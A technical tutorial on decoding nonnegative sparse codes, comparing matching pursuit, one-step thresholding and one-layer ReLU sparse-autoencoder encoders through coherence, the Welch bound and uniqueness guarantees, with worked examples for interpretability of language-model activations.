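# Decoding nonnegative sparse codes: matching pursuit, one-step thresholding and the one-layer ReLU encoder

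## The decoding problem and the three decoders

Sparse coding describes a vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors drawn from a much larger fixed collection. The collection is called a dictionary, its members are atoms, and the list of weights is a code. Decoding means finding the code, given the vector and the dictionary. In the nonnegative version, every weight is zero or positive, so an atom is either absent or present to some degree. Kueng and Jung (2016), in *Robust Nonnegative Sparse Recovery and the Nullspace Property of 0/1 Measurements*, describe an engineering example in which a few devices in a wireless network transmit at once, each with its own signal and an unknown strength, and the receiver has to work out from the sum which devices transmitted.

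In symbols the model is

y = Dx + e, with x ≥ 0.

Here y has d entries, and the dictionary D is a d × m matrix whose columns a₁, …, a_m are the atoms, each of length 1. The code x has m entries, of which only k are nonzero, and the positions of those k form the support. The vector e is the difference between y and Dx. Decoding is difficult because m is larger than d, so there are more unknowns than equations.

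### Why interpretability researchers meet this problem

An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer of a neural network produces for a given input. Much interpretability research starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that such a vector is roughly a weighted sum of directions, one per concept. Networks seem to use more of these directions than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that concepts can add up linearly even when a linear method can't recover them. For a million concepts with 100 active at a time, they estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. These rough estimates omit constant factors, but a typical hidden size of 4,096 falls between them.

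Researchers often get the dictionary from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to encode activations as sparse codes and reconstruct the activations from those codes. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) write the encoder as a single matrix multiplication, a bias and a simple nonlinearity. The decoder multiplies the code by another matrix and adds another bias. After training, the columns of the decoder matrix, scaled to length 1, are the atoms, and y is an activation minus the decoder's bias.

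Once a dictionary D has been learned, the remaining task is to find the code of each new activation. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, call this task sparse inference and distinguish it from dictionary learning, the task of finding D. The usual choice is the encoder trained with the dictionary, but O'Neill and colleagues also test keeping the trained decoder, discarding the encoder and solving an optimisation problem for each input. Better inference cannot make up for a bad dictionary. In controlled experiments, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found SAE dictionaries whose atoms pointed in substantially wrong directions, and better inference on the same atoms did not close the gap.

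The sign constraint also comes from SAE practice. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) note that the common nonlinearities, ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) and TopK (which keeps the k largest entries), restrict active coefficients to positive values. They add, citing Zhu and colleagues, that trained dictionaries often contain both an atom and a near-copy of its opposite, since one atom cannot have a negative weight.

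### Support, values and reconstruction

Decoding y can mean finding which atoms are active (the support), how strongly each is active (the values), or a code x̂ for which Dx̂ is close to y (the reconstruction). Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Finding the support is the hard part. If the support is correct and its atoms are linearly independent, least squares recovers the coefficients exactly when e = 0, and otherwise with an error that scales with e. Refitting means solving for the coefficients on a chosen support, subject to the sign constraint.

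*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that picks atoms and then refits their coefficients by least squares. At one setting, the two chose supports that overlapped by roughly 82 per cent on held-out data, but they computed the coefficients differently. The encoder used its raw pre-activations without refitting, and the paper attributes an improvement of 0.024 in relative error to the greedy method's refit.

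Reconstruction is the easiest goal to measure, and on real activations it is usually the only one anyone can check directly, because the true code is unknown. But it is weak evidence about the other two. When m > d, there are nonzero vectors v with Dv = 0, and adding such a v to a code changes the code but not the reconstruction.

Requiring the code to be sparse and nonnegative removes many of these alternatives, but not always all of them. For example, a dictionary in the plane might have four unit-length atoms, at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. The point y = (1, 1) is the sum of the atoms at 0 and 90 degrees, and also about 0.73 times the sum of the atoms at 30 and 60 degrees. Both codes are nonnegative, use two atoms and reconstruct y perfectly, yet they have no atom in common.

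Nelson and colleagues prove a related result for whole encoders. They show that there is a dictionary for which any continuous k-sparse encoder that uses every atom some of the time can be matched in reconstruction accuracy by another encoder that picks different supports on a set of inputs with positive probability. Reconstruction error then gives no reason to prefer one encoder to the other.

### Three vectors at 120 degrees

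A very small dictionary already shows most of what makes decoding difficult. It has three unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

So d = 2 and m = 3, and any two distinct atoms have inner product −1/2. O'Neill and colleagues illustrate the limits of SAE encoders with a picture of the same size, three sources in two dimensions with at most two active.

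The three atoms sum to zero. If x is a code for y, then so is x + c(1, 1, 1) for every number c, and there are no other codes. Now require the code to be nonnegative with at most two active atoms. Start from any code and lower or raise c until the smallest of the three entries is exactly zero. Lowering c any further makes an entry negative, and raising it makes all three atoms active. Every y in the plane therefore has exactly one such code, and there is a formula for it:

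x_i = (2/3)(a_iᵀy − min_j a_jᵀy).

The sign constraint is needed for uniqueness here. Take y = 2a₁ + a₂, whose nonnegative two-atom code is (2, 1, 0). If negative weights were allowed, (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2) would also represent y with two atoms each. By a theorem of Donoho and Elad, set out in PlanetMath's *uniqueness of a sparse solution*, codes with at most k nonzero entries and no sign constraint are unique for every y exactly when k is less than half the spark, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. The spark of this dictionary is 3, so without the sign constraint uniqueness is guaranteed only for k = 1. Nonnegativity extends the guarantee to k = 2.

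### The decoders

Positive one-step thresholding uses one matrix multiplication to compute Dᵀy, the inner product of y with every atom, and keeps the entries above a positive threshold. It does not correct this selection afterwards.

Nonnegative orthogonal matching pursuit (NNOMP) builds the support one atom at a time. At each step it adds the atom with the largest positive inner product with the residual (the part of y not yet accounted for), then refits all the coefficients by nonnegative least squares. *K-step analysis of orthogonal greedy algorithms for non-negative sparse representations* (Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to a 2008 paper by Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky.

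The one-layer ReLU encoder, used in a standard SAE, computes x̂ = max(0, Wy + b). Its weights may be tied (W = Dᵀ) or free (W trained separately from D). Either way, it applies the same function to every input, which can produce worse codes than solving for each input's code separately. This loss in code quality is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap closes only when the chosen type of encoder can produce the best sparse code for every activation and training finds an encoder that does.

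### Coherence, amplitude ratio and interference

The coherence of a dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms:

μ = max over i ≠ j of |a_iᵀa_j|.

The coherence μ would be 0 if the atoms were orthogonal, which is impossible when m > d, and it approaches 1 when two atoms nearly coincide or nearly oppose each other. These two cases affect nonnegative codes differently, so it helps to measure them separately. Let μ⁺ be the largest positive inner product between two atoms and μ⁻ the absolute value of the most negative one, each being 0 if there is none. The 120-degree atoms have μ = μ⁻ = 1/2 and μ⁺ = 0. The opposing pairs in SAE dictionaries push μ⁻ towards 1 without raising μ⁺ in the same way.

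The amplitude ratio r of a code is its smallest nonzero coefficient divided by its largest, so r = 1 means that all active atoms have the same coefficient. For a class of codes, r is the lowest ratio that the class allows.

Interference connects the two. With tied weights, the pre-activation of unit i, before any bias, is

a_iᵀy = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (a_iᵀa_j) x_j + a_iᵀe.

The first term is the coefficient to recover. The sum after it is the interference from the other active atoms, and its absolute value is at most μ times the sum of their coefficients. With free weights, row i of W replaces a_i, so x_i is multiplied by the inner product of that row with a_i.

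For y = a₁ + a₂ in the 120-degree dictionary, the pre-activations are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. Their signs give the correct support, but the two positive values are half the true coefficients. Doubling the first coefficient gives y = 2a₁ + a₂ and r = 1/2. Atom 2 is still active with coefficient 1, but the pre-activation of unit 2 is now 1 − (1/2)·2 = 0 because interference from atom 1 cancels its contribution exactly.

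### What nonnegativity adds

In the 120-degree dictionary, the code was unique only among codes with at most two active atoms. But Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky (2008) showed in *On the Uniqueness of Nonnegative Sparse Solutions to Underdetermined Systems of Equations* that if the row span of D meets the positive orthant, a sufficiently sparse nonnegative solution of Dx = y is the only nonnegative solution, sparse or dense.

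The row-span condition is that some vector t satisfies a_iᵀt > 0 for every atom a_i. Geometrically, this means all the atoms lie strictly on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. Kueng and Jung give the equivalent condition that the origin lies outside the convex hull of the atoms.

To state how sparse is sparse enough, write w_i = a_iᵀt and define a one-sided coherence

σ = max over i ≠ j of |a_iᵀa_j| · w_i/w_j,

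which is never smaller than μ. In the form that Ramamurthy, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2013) give in *Recovering Non-negative and Combined Sparse Representations*, the requirement is k < ½(1 + 1/σ). One may choose t to make σ as small as possible.

Every code of y has the same weighted total, Σ w_i x_i = tᵀy. Suppose x′ is a second nonnegative code, and let v_i = w_i(x′_i − x_i). These changes sum to zero, and those off the support of x are nonnegative, so at least half of the total absolute change falls on the k atoms of the support. Since D(x′ − x) = 0, taking the inner product with a_i shows that |v_i| is at most σ times the sum of the other |v_j|. A single atom can therefore account for at most a fraction σ/(1 + σ) of the total absolute change. When k < ½(1 + 1/σ), k atoms together would account for less than half of any nonzero total, so x′ must equal x.

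Ramamurthy and colleagues also state a stronger theorem, with the ordinary coherence μ in place of σ, but it cannot be right as stated. The atoms at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees satisfy the row-span condition and have μ ≈ 0.87, so the theorem would make every one-atom code the only nonnegative code for its signal. But the atom at 30 degrees is also about 0.58 times the sum of the atoms at 0 and 60 degrees. Their proof relies on the claim that rescaling the atoms leaves the relevant faces of a polytope intact, which is false in this example. The example does not contradict the 2008 condition, because σ is at least 1 for these atoms whatever the choice of t, so no k ≥ 1 satisfies the condition.

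The row-span condition always holds for a dictionary with nonnegative entries, where t = (1, …, 1) satisfies it. It fails for the 120-degree atoms, whose inner products with any t sum to zero. Wang, Xu and Tang (2010), in *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System*, showed that the condition is also necessary for any nonnegative solution to be unique. A single pair of exactly opposite atoms violates it. The condition requires all atoms to lie in a common half-space. By Wendel's theorem, atoms in independent random directions do so with probability one half when m = 2d, and the probability falls quickly as m/d grows. For a typical SAE dictionary, then, a code can realistically be expected to be unique only among sparse nonnegative codes, as in the 120-degree example.

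Even when the sparse code is unique, a decoder still has to find it. Under the conditions of the 2008 theorem this is tractable, because recovery reduces to finding any nonnegative solution, as Shadmi, Jung and Caire (2019) explain in *Sparse Non-Negative Recovery from Biased Subgaussian Measurements using NNLS*. Nonnegative least squares over the whole dictionary finds one, but it requires an iterative optimisation over all m coefficients for each input. Without such conditions, finding the sparsest nonnegative code is NP-hard in general, as Kueng and Jung note. Simpler decoders need far less computation than either approach, but they can miss the correct code. For y = 2a₁ + a₂, the only nonnegative code with at most two atoms is (2, 1, 0), but Dᵀy = (1.5, 0, −1.5), so one-step thresholding loses atom 2 at every positive threshold.

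## Measuring a dictionary's coherence, and the lowest value it can have

For y = 2a₁ + a₂ in the 120-degree dictionary, interference from atom 1 cancelled atom 2 completely. Interference depends on the inner products between atoms, which we can compute from the dictionary before decoding any activations. The Gram matrix DᵀD contains these inner products, with a_iᵀa_j in row i and column j. When every atom is scaled to length 1, the diagonal entries are all 1, and only the off-diagonal entries affect interference.

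### What to compute from DᵀD

The coherence μ and the signed coherences μ⁺ and μ⁻ all come from the off-diagonal entries. For nonnegative codes, μ⁺ and μ⁻ govern different errors. Take e = 0. If atom i is inactive, its pre-activation with tied weights satisfies

a_iᵀy = Σ_j (a_iᵀa_j) x_j ≤ μ⁺ Σ_j x_j,

so only positive overlaps can make an inactive atom look active. If atom i is active,

a_iᵀy ≥ x_i − μ⁻ Σ_{j≠i} x_j,

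so only negative overlaps can make an active atom look weaker than it is. If coefficients could take either sign, every overlap could cause both errors, and μ alone would do.

ReLU adds to this asymmetry. When a single atom is active and overlaps all the others negatively, ReLU sets every other unit to zero and recovers the correct support, but it does not remove positive overlaps. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), recovery is still possible under positive interference with TopK or with JumpReLU, which zeroes every value below a learned threshold.

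Mixon, Bajwa and Calderbank (2011) point out in *Frame Coherence and Sparse Signal Processing* that reversing an atom's sign leaves μ unchanged, although it can change the average overlap. For nonnegative codes the reversal produces a different dictionary, and μ does not reflect the difference. Replacing a₁ by −a₁ in the 120-degree example leaves μ at 1/2 but raises μ⁺ from 0 to 1/2. Since −a₁ = a₂ + a₃, the vector (−1, 0) now has one code with a single atom and another with two, so codes with at most two atoms are no longer unique, as they were before the reversal.

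All three numbers describe pairs of atoms, while an activation usually contains many atoms at once. The cumulative coherence μ₁(k) is the largest total overlap, in absolute value, between one atom and k others:

μ₁(k) = max over i, and over sets S of k atoms without i, of Σ_{j∈S} |a_iᵀa_j|.

μ₁(k) is found by summing the k largest off-diagonal absolute values in each column of DᵀD and taking the largest sum. If k atoms are active and no coefficient exceeds x_max, the interference is at most μ₁(k)·x_max at an inactive unit and μ₁(k−1)·x_max at an active one. Summing only the positive entries, or only the negative ones, gives a separate limit for each of the two errors.

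Lu (2026) notes in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* that μ₁(k) always lies between μ and kμ. It reaches kμ only if some atom overlaps k others as strongly as the worst pair in the dictionary. Suppose 50 mutually orthogonal planes each contain three atoms 120 degrees apart, so that d = 100 and m = 150. Every atom overlaps two others by 1/2 in absolute value and is orthogonal to the remaining 147. For k = 10, the upper bound kμ is 5, but μ₁(10) is 1.

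Cumulative coherence also bounds the error from refitting. Lu shows that for any k atoms, the eigenvalues of their Gram matrix lie between 1 − μ₁(k−1) and 1 + μ₁(k−1). If μ₁(k−1) < 1, refitting on the correct support with a residual e therefore gives a coefficient error of at most ‖e‖₂ / √(1 − μ₁(k−1)).

### The Welch bound

When m > d, the overlaps cannot all be zero, and the rank and trace of DᵀD give a lower bound on the largest one. DᵀD has rank at most d, so at most d of its eigenvalues, λ₁, …, λ_d, are nonzero. They sum to the trace, which is m because each of the m diagonal entries is 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their squares sum to at least m²/d.

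For a symmetric matrix, the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries. The diagonal contributes m to that sum, which leaves

Σ_{i≠j} (a_iᵀa_j)² ≥ m²/d − m = m(m−d)/d.

There are m(m−1) off-diagonal entries, and the largest square is at least the average square. Hence

μ ≥ √((m−d)/(d(m−1))).

This is the Welch bound. For three atoms in the plane it gives √(1/4) = 1/2, which the 120-degree atoms meet. A dictionary meets the bound only if its d nonzero eigenvalues are all equal and its overlaps all have the same absolute value. Such a dictionary is called an equiangular tight frame. *A Delsarte-Style Proof of the Bukh-Cox Bound* (2019) describes the existence of these frames as an open question in general, though mathematicians have constructed them for some sizes and ruled them out for others. Four atoms in the plane cannot meet the bound, which is about 0.58.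 Mixon and colleagues report that the lowest coherence m atoms in the plane can have is cos(π/m), which is about 0.71 for m = 4.

As m grows with d fixed, the Welch bound levels off at 1/√d, but the true minimum keeps rising because more atoms must fit in the same d dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) uses a sharper result for this regime, that an m × m matrix with ones on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of size at most ε must have rank at least of order log m / (ε² log(1/ε)). The dictionary's Gram matrix has rank at most d, so ε cannot stay fixed while m grows without limit.

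The bound limits only the absolute values of the overlaps, but making them all negative, as in the 120-degree dictionary, works only for small m. The entries of DᵀD add up to the squared length of a₁ + … + a_m, which cannot be negative, so the average off-diagonal entry is at least −1/(m−1). This limit is −1/2 for three atoms, which every pair can reach, but only about −0.00006 for 16,896 atoms. A set of nonzero vectors in d dimensions with no positive pairwise inner products has at most 2d members, so any dictionary with m > 2d has μ⁺ > 0.

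### The same floor for free weights

With free weights, the overlaps that matter are the entries of WD. Entry (i, j) is w_iᵀa_j, the response of unit i to atom j, where w_i is row i of W written as a column. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows that the same argument gives the Welch bound for every W, trained or not, for which WD has ones on its diagonal.

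WD is usually not symmetric, so singular values take the place of eigenvalues. The trace m is at most the sum of the singular values. At most d of these are nonzero, because W has only d columns. Their sum is therefore at most √d times the square root of the sum of their squares, and that sum of squares is again the sum of all the squared entries. This gives

m² ≤ d (m + Σ_{i≠j} (w_iᵀa_j)²),

and the rest follows as before. Some unit must respond to some other atom with at least √((m−d)/(d(m−1))) times its response to its own atom, for equal coefficients.

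The condition on the diagonal is essential because shrinking W can make every off-diagonal entry tiny. In an example with the 120-degree atoms, Borobia and colleagues multiply the rows of Dᵀ by 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20, which lowers the largest off-diagonal entry to 1/20. Each unit's response to its own atom shrinks by the same factor as its row, and rescaling the rows to restore unit responses brings the largest off-diagonal entry back to 1/2.

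Free weights can still improve on Dᵀ for a given dictionary. If D has rank d, the row with a unit response to atom i and the smallest sum of squared responses to the other atoms is

w_i = (DDᵀ)⁻¹a_i / h_i, with h_i = a_iᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹a_i,

and the remaining sum of squares is 1/h_i − 1. The numbers h_i, called leverages, always add up to d. If they are all equal, this encoder reaches the floor in the mean-square sense. Borobia and colleagues found that random dictionaries come within 0.05 per cent of it.

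A low mean square does not guarantee a low maximum. Borobia and colleagues consider a dictionary made of several copies of one orthonormal basis. It has the lowest possible mean square, but it contains identical atoms, which no decoder can tell apart.

The atoms at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees show how far a better W can reduce the largest entry. With tied weights, the unit for the atom at 0 degrees responds to the other three with 0.87, 0.5 and 0. Using the row (1, −0.58) instead changes these responses to 0.58, 0 and −0.58. No row gives a similar improvement for the atom at 30 degrees, because that atom is 0.58 times the sum of its two neighbours. A unit that responds to it with 1 must therefore respond to at least one neighbour with 0.87 or more.

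### 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions

O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model whose activation vectors have 768 entries. For this size the Welch bound is

μ ≥ √(16,128 / (768 × 16,895)) ≈ 0.035.

The standard worst-case limit on the number of active atoms k is k < ½(1 + 1/μ). Without noise, NNOMP recovers any code within this limit, and no other code with k or fewer atoms produces the same signal. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) applies the uniqueness result to features of language models. When the coherence μ is at its lowest possible value, the limit is about 14.7, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active atoms.

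Even that limit assumes an ideal dictionary, and none exists at this size. By a theorem of Peter Neumann, d dimensions can hold more than 2d equiangular lines only if 1/μ is an odd integer, and here 1/μ would be about 28.4. Using cumulative coherence instead does not raise the limit. Lu gives a weaker sufficient condition for uniqueness, μ₁(k) + μ₁(k−1) < 1, but proves that μ₁(k) is at least k times the Welch bound whenever k < √(m−1), here up to k = 129. The condition therefore requires (2k−1) × 0.0353 < 1, so the largest k that can satisfy it is again 14.

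The standard SAE that O'Neill and colleagues trained used 35.66 active atoms on average. A guarantee for 36 atoms would need μ < 1/71, or about 0.014. With 16,896 atoms, the Welch bound rules out a coherence that low in fewer than about 3,900 dimensions.

Random directions do much worse than the floor. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, prove that the largest overlap among m independent random directions behaves like 2√(ln m / d) when ln m is small compared with d. This gives 0.225 here, and their correction terms lower it to about 0.21. Either value allows only two active atoms, since three would need μ < 0.2. (Lu cites the same paper but prints √(2 ln m / d), which would give 0.16 and allow three.)

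The typical overlap between two random directions is about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036, almost the same as the lowest possible coherence. But a dictionary of this size contains about 143 million pairs, and the largest overlap among them is about six times the typical one, which lowers the guarantee from 14 atoms to two.

### Why the maximum is a harsh summary

A near-duplicate pair of atoms weakens the guarantee even more. If one pair in this dictionary has an inner product of 0.95, then ½(1 + 1/μ) is about 1.03, and the guarantee covers only codes with a single active atom, however well separated the other atoms are. Yet if 36 active atoms were drawn at random, only about 0.4 per cent of codes would contain either member of the pair, and about four in a million would contain both.

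When one member is active, the damage is confined to the pair. The active member adds 95 per cent as much to its near-copy's pre-activation as to its own, so one-step thresholding will often select both. The reconstruction can still be accurate, as *Compressed Sensing with Coherent and Redundant Dictionaries* (2010) illustrates with the extreme case of two identical atoms. An almost opposite pair raises μ just as much but does less harm, because when only one member is active, it contributes negatively to the other's pre-activation.

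Decoding may also succeed beyond the worst-case limit. Lu notes that if the entries of D are independent draws from a continuous distribution, any d atoms are linearly independent with probability one. In d = 768 dimensions, codes with up to 384 atoms are then unique, although coherence guarantees uniqueness only for codes with up to two atoms.

Some of this pessimism comes from covering every possible support. *Perfect Recovery Conditions For Non-Negative Sparse Modeling* (2015) instead studies conditions for one given support, on the grounds that many combinations of atoms may never occur. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, bring in the data directly. They multiply each overlap by the average product of the two coefficients,

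I_ij = (a_iᵀa_j) · E[x_i x_j],

so that a pair counts in proportion to how often, and how strongly, its atoms are active together. While they trained SAEs on activations of the language model Pythia-160M, the squared overlap across all pairs rose, but the squared values of I_ij fell from an early peak. Judged by DᵀD alone, those dictionaries were getting worse.

However, I_ij misses some false detections that matter when choosing a decoder. It is zero for two near-duplicate atoms that are never active together, even though each can still trigger a false detection of the other. It is therefore still worth checking each atom's overlaps. The largest positive and most negative off-diagonal entries in each column of DᵀD show which atoms are at risk, and a histogram of these values shows whether a high μ comes from a few pairs or from the whole dictionary. Before this check, it makes sense to remove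 atoms that never activate, since they can only add false detections. They made up 11 per cent of the dictionary in the GPT-2 SAE.

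## One-step positive thresholding and the choice of bias

One-step thresholding has a soft and a hard version, both of which apply a threshold β ≥ 0 to the pre-activations Dᵀy.

The soft version subtracts β from every pre-activation and sets negative results to zero:

x̂ = max(0, Dᵀy − β) = ReLU(Dᵀy − β).

One-step positive thresholding with threshold β is a one-layer ReLU encoder with tied weights and a bias of −β in every unit. Papyan, Romano and Elad used this equivalence in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016) to treat a network's forward pass as a sparse decoder.

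The hard version keeps the same atoms but leaves their values alone:

x̂_i = a_iᵀy if a_iᵀy > β, and 0 otherwise.

With β = 0.3, the soft version reduces a pre-activation of 0.9 to 0.6, while the hard version leaves it at 0.9. Huang, Kong and Lucey (2017), in *CNNs are Globally Optimal Given Multi-Layer Support*, replaced ReLU with the hard version in image classifiers and saw no drawback.

In SAEs the hard version is called JumpReLU, and *Jumping Ahead* (2024) gives each unit its own learned threshold. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that JumpReLU's output is piecewise constant in the threshold, so ordinary gradients can't be used to learn it. *Jumping Ahead* instead uses an approximate gradient when a pre-activation falls in a small window around the threshold. Papyan and colleagues had already suggested that training difficulties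 of this kind might explain why deep learning settled on ReLU.

Both versions also solve a small optimisation problem. For a pre-activation z, the soft output is the p ≥ 0 that minimises ½(p − z)² + βp, so the bias acts as a price per unit of coefficient, as Murdock and Lucey (2020), in *Dataless Model Selection with the Deep Frame Potential*, note. The hard version instead charges a fixed price of β²/2 for each active atom. Setting p = z saves z²/2, which is worth the price only when z > β. (Papyan and colleagues and Huang and colleagues write the fixed price as β, but that would put the threshold at √(2β).)

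Neither problem contains the overlaps between atoms. The squared reconstruction error is

‖y − Dx‖² = ‖y‖² − 2xᵀDᵀy + xᵀDᵀDx,

and thresholding amounts to replacing DᵀD with the identity matrix, as if the atoms were orthogonal. Papyan and colleagues point out that soft thresholding is the first step of a longer algorithm, iterative soft thresholding, started from x = 0 with step size 1. The later steps correct for the overlaps.

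### When one threshold separates the atoms

Suppose e = 0 and the code has k active atoms with coefficients between x_min and x_max. Replacing every interfering coefficient with x_max in the earlier signed bounds gives, for an active unit,

a_iᵀy ≥ x_min − (k−1)μ⁻x_max.

For an inactive unit the limit is

a_iᵀy ≤ kμ⁺x_max.

A threshold finds the correct support if every active pre-activation lies above it and no inactive one does. Any β in the following interval will do:

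kμ⁺x_max ≤ β < x_min − (k−1)μ⁻x_max.

Dividing by x_max shows that the interval is nonempty exactly when

kμ⁺ + (k−1)μ⁻ < r.

This signed condition is an elementary derivation from the two bounds above. The published guarantees use the ordinary coherence μ in place of both μ⁺ and μ⁻, which turns the condition into (2k−1)μ < r, or

k < ½(1 + r/μ).

For example, suppose μ⁺ = μ⁻ = 0.05 and five atoms are active, with coefficients between 0.8 and 1. Inactive pre-activations are then at most 0.25 and active ones at least 0.6, so any threshold in [0.25, 0.6) recovers the support.

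At r = 1 the unsigned limit equals NNOMP's. It falls as the coefficients become more unequal, while NNOMP's limit does not depend on r. For a dictionary the size of the GPT-2 SAE, the ceiling of 14 active atoms at r = 1 drops to seven at r = 1/2 and one at r = 1/10.

A variant keeps the k largest pre-activations instead of all those above a threshold. It succeeds whenever some threshold would separate the pre-activations of active features from those of inactive ones, and it needs k as an input instead of β. *Learning Simple Thresholded Features with Sparse Support Recovery* (2018) proves that this rule succeeds under a slightly stricter condition, 2kμ ≤ r.

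These conditions assume the worst case, in which every interfering atom has the largest coefficient and the most harmful overlap. Random supports usually do better because much of their interference cancels. Even with worst-case overlaps, the amplitude-ratio condition can be too pessimistic, and the earlier bounds, which use the sum of the coefficients, are less strict. Take μ⁺ = μ⁻ = 0.05 again, with one coefficient of 1 and four of 0.3. The ratio r is 0.3, below the 0.45 that the condition requires for k = 5. But the coefficients sum to only 2.2, so inactive pre-activations are at most 0.11 and active ones are at least 0.205, and a threshold of 0.15 selects exactly the five active atoms.

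### One bias for every input

The allowed interval scales with the code. If y triples, both ends of the interval triple too. In the example with coefficients between 0.8 and 1, the interval [0.25, 0.6) becomes [0.75, 1.8), which does not overlap the original. A trained encoder has a fixed bias, so it cannot work at both scales, even though both codes have the same amplitude ratio.

For a fixed bias, x_min and x_max must be the smallest and largest coefficients over all the codes to be decoded, and r must be their ratio. This ratio can be much lower than the ratio within any single code. Keeping the k largest pre-activations avoids the problem, because multiplying y by a positive number does not change their order. A threshold proportional to the largest pre-activation also avoids it, provided the within-code ratio is high enough.

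The units need not share a bias either. For unit i, let P_i be the sum of the k largest positive overlaps in column i of DᵀD, and N_i the total size of the k − 1 most negative ones. If there are fewer overlaps of the required sign, the sum takes those there are. Unit i is then correct for every code in the class if its threshold satisfies

P_i x_max ≤ β_i < x_min − N_i x_max.

With a separate threshold for each unit, near-duplicate atoms restrict only their own units. If two atoms have an inner product of 0.95, their units have a usable interval only when x_min exceeds 0.95x_max, but the other units' intervals still depend on their own overlaps. With a shared threshold, that one pair would raise the lower limit for the entire dictionary.

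### Noise and the size of the error

If the noise satisfies ‖e‖₂ ≤ ε, then |a_iᵀe| ≤ ε for every atom, because the atoms have length 1. Noise can raise the largest inactive pre-activation by ε and lower the smallest active one by ε. The interval shrinks at both ends:

kμ⁺x_max + ε ≤ β < x_min − (k−1)μ⁻x_max − ε.

Using μ for both signs gives the condition in Papyan and colleagues' Lemmas 7 and 9:

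k < ½(1 + r/μ) − ε/(μx_max).

Their paper concerns convolutional networks and counts active atoms within local regions of the signal. They note that the results also hold for dictionaries without convolutional structure, where the local count is k.

With β in the allowed interval, both lemmas guarantee the correct support. Lemma 7, for hard thresholding, also bounds the error in the values:

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ √k (ε + μ(k−1)x_max).

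Lemma 9, for soft thresholding, adds β inside the brackets:

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ √k (ε + μ(k−1)x_max + β).

Lemma 9 covers a two-sided operator that also keeps large negative values. Under the lemma's conditions this makes no difference for nonnegative codes, because every inactive pre-activation lies between −β and β.

Neither bound reaches zero when ε = 0 and k > 1. Papyan and colleagues stress that the values stay wrong even without noise, because thresholding finds the atoms but does not solve for their coefficients. The signed bounds also show that, for any β in the allowed interval, soft thresholding underestimates every active coefficient by at least μ⁺x_max. This is because interference and noise can raise an active pre-activation by at most (k−1)μ⁺x_max + ε, while β is at least kμ⁺x_max + ε.

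Papyan and colleagues compared the hard and soft versions on synthetic three-layer signals with signed codes and no noise. With the thresholds from their theorems, both versions recovered every support, and the hard version had smaller errors. They then gave the soft version the lowest threshold that left the right number of active atoms. This reduced its errors, but they were still larger than those of the hard version.

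For some codes, however, soft thresholding is more accurate than hard thresholding. Suppose five active atoms with coefficients of 1 overlap one another by 0.05, and no inactive atom overlaps any of them by more than 0.05. Each active pre-activation is 1.2, which hard thresholding returns unchanged. Soft thresholding with β = 0.25 returns 0.95, because subtracting β removes the 0.2 of interference and 0.05 of the coefficient.

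The bound with ε assumes the worst possible noise. Random noise is less harmful because it spreads over all d dimensions. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each dimension, Ben-Haim, Eldar and Elad (2009), in *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise*, prove that keeping the k largest pre-activations finds the support with high probability if

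x_min − (2k−1)μx_max ≥ 2σ√(2(1+α) log m),

where a larger α > 0 gives a higher probability of success. For 16,896 atoms and α = 1, the right-hand side is about 12.5σ and the probability exceeds 99.999 per cent. The worst-case condition would need a margin of about 55σ in 768 dimensions, since the length of such a noise vector is about 28σ. The smaller margin applies only if e really is random. Part of an SAE's residual may come from concepts missing from the dictionary, and nothing prevents it from pointing along particular atoms.

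Reducing the noise does not help thresholding when it fails because of the amplitude ratio. In one simulation, Ben-Haim and colleagues used a dictionary of 512 atoms in 256 dimensions with a coherence of 1/16, and codes with five active atoms and Gaussian coefficients of either sign. As the noise fell, the error of orthogonal matching pursuit approached that of least squares on the true support, but the error of thresholding levelled off. Papyan and colleagues found that thresholding failed to recover the supports of five-layer signals with a poor amplitude ratio, although an ℓ₁ method recovered them all.

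The encoder's rows need not match the atoms exactly. *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (2018) analyses ReLU encoders whose unit-length rows lie within δ of the atoms. The inner product of each row with its own atom is then at least 1 − δ²/2 instead of 1, and the bound on interference rises from kμx_max to x_max√(k²μ² + kδ²).

### The 120-degree atoms with tied weights

With one active atom of coefficient c, the 120-degree dictionary gives the pre-activations c, −c/2 and −c/2, so zero bias recovers the code exactly, whatever the size of c. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* proves more generally that tied weights are optimal for an SAE if no two atoms overlap positively and codes are so sparse that almost all have a single active atom. When m > 2d, some pair of atoms must overlap positively, so zero bias cannot exactly recover every code with one active atom.

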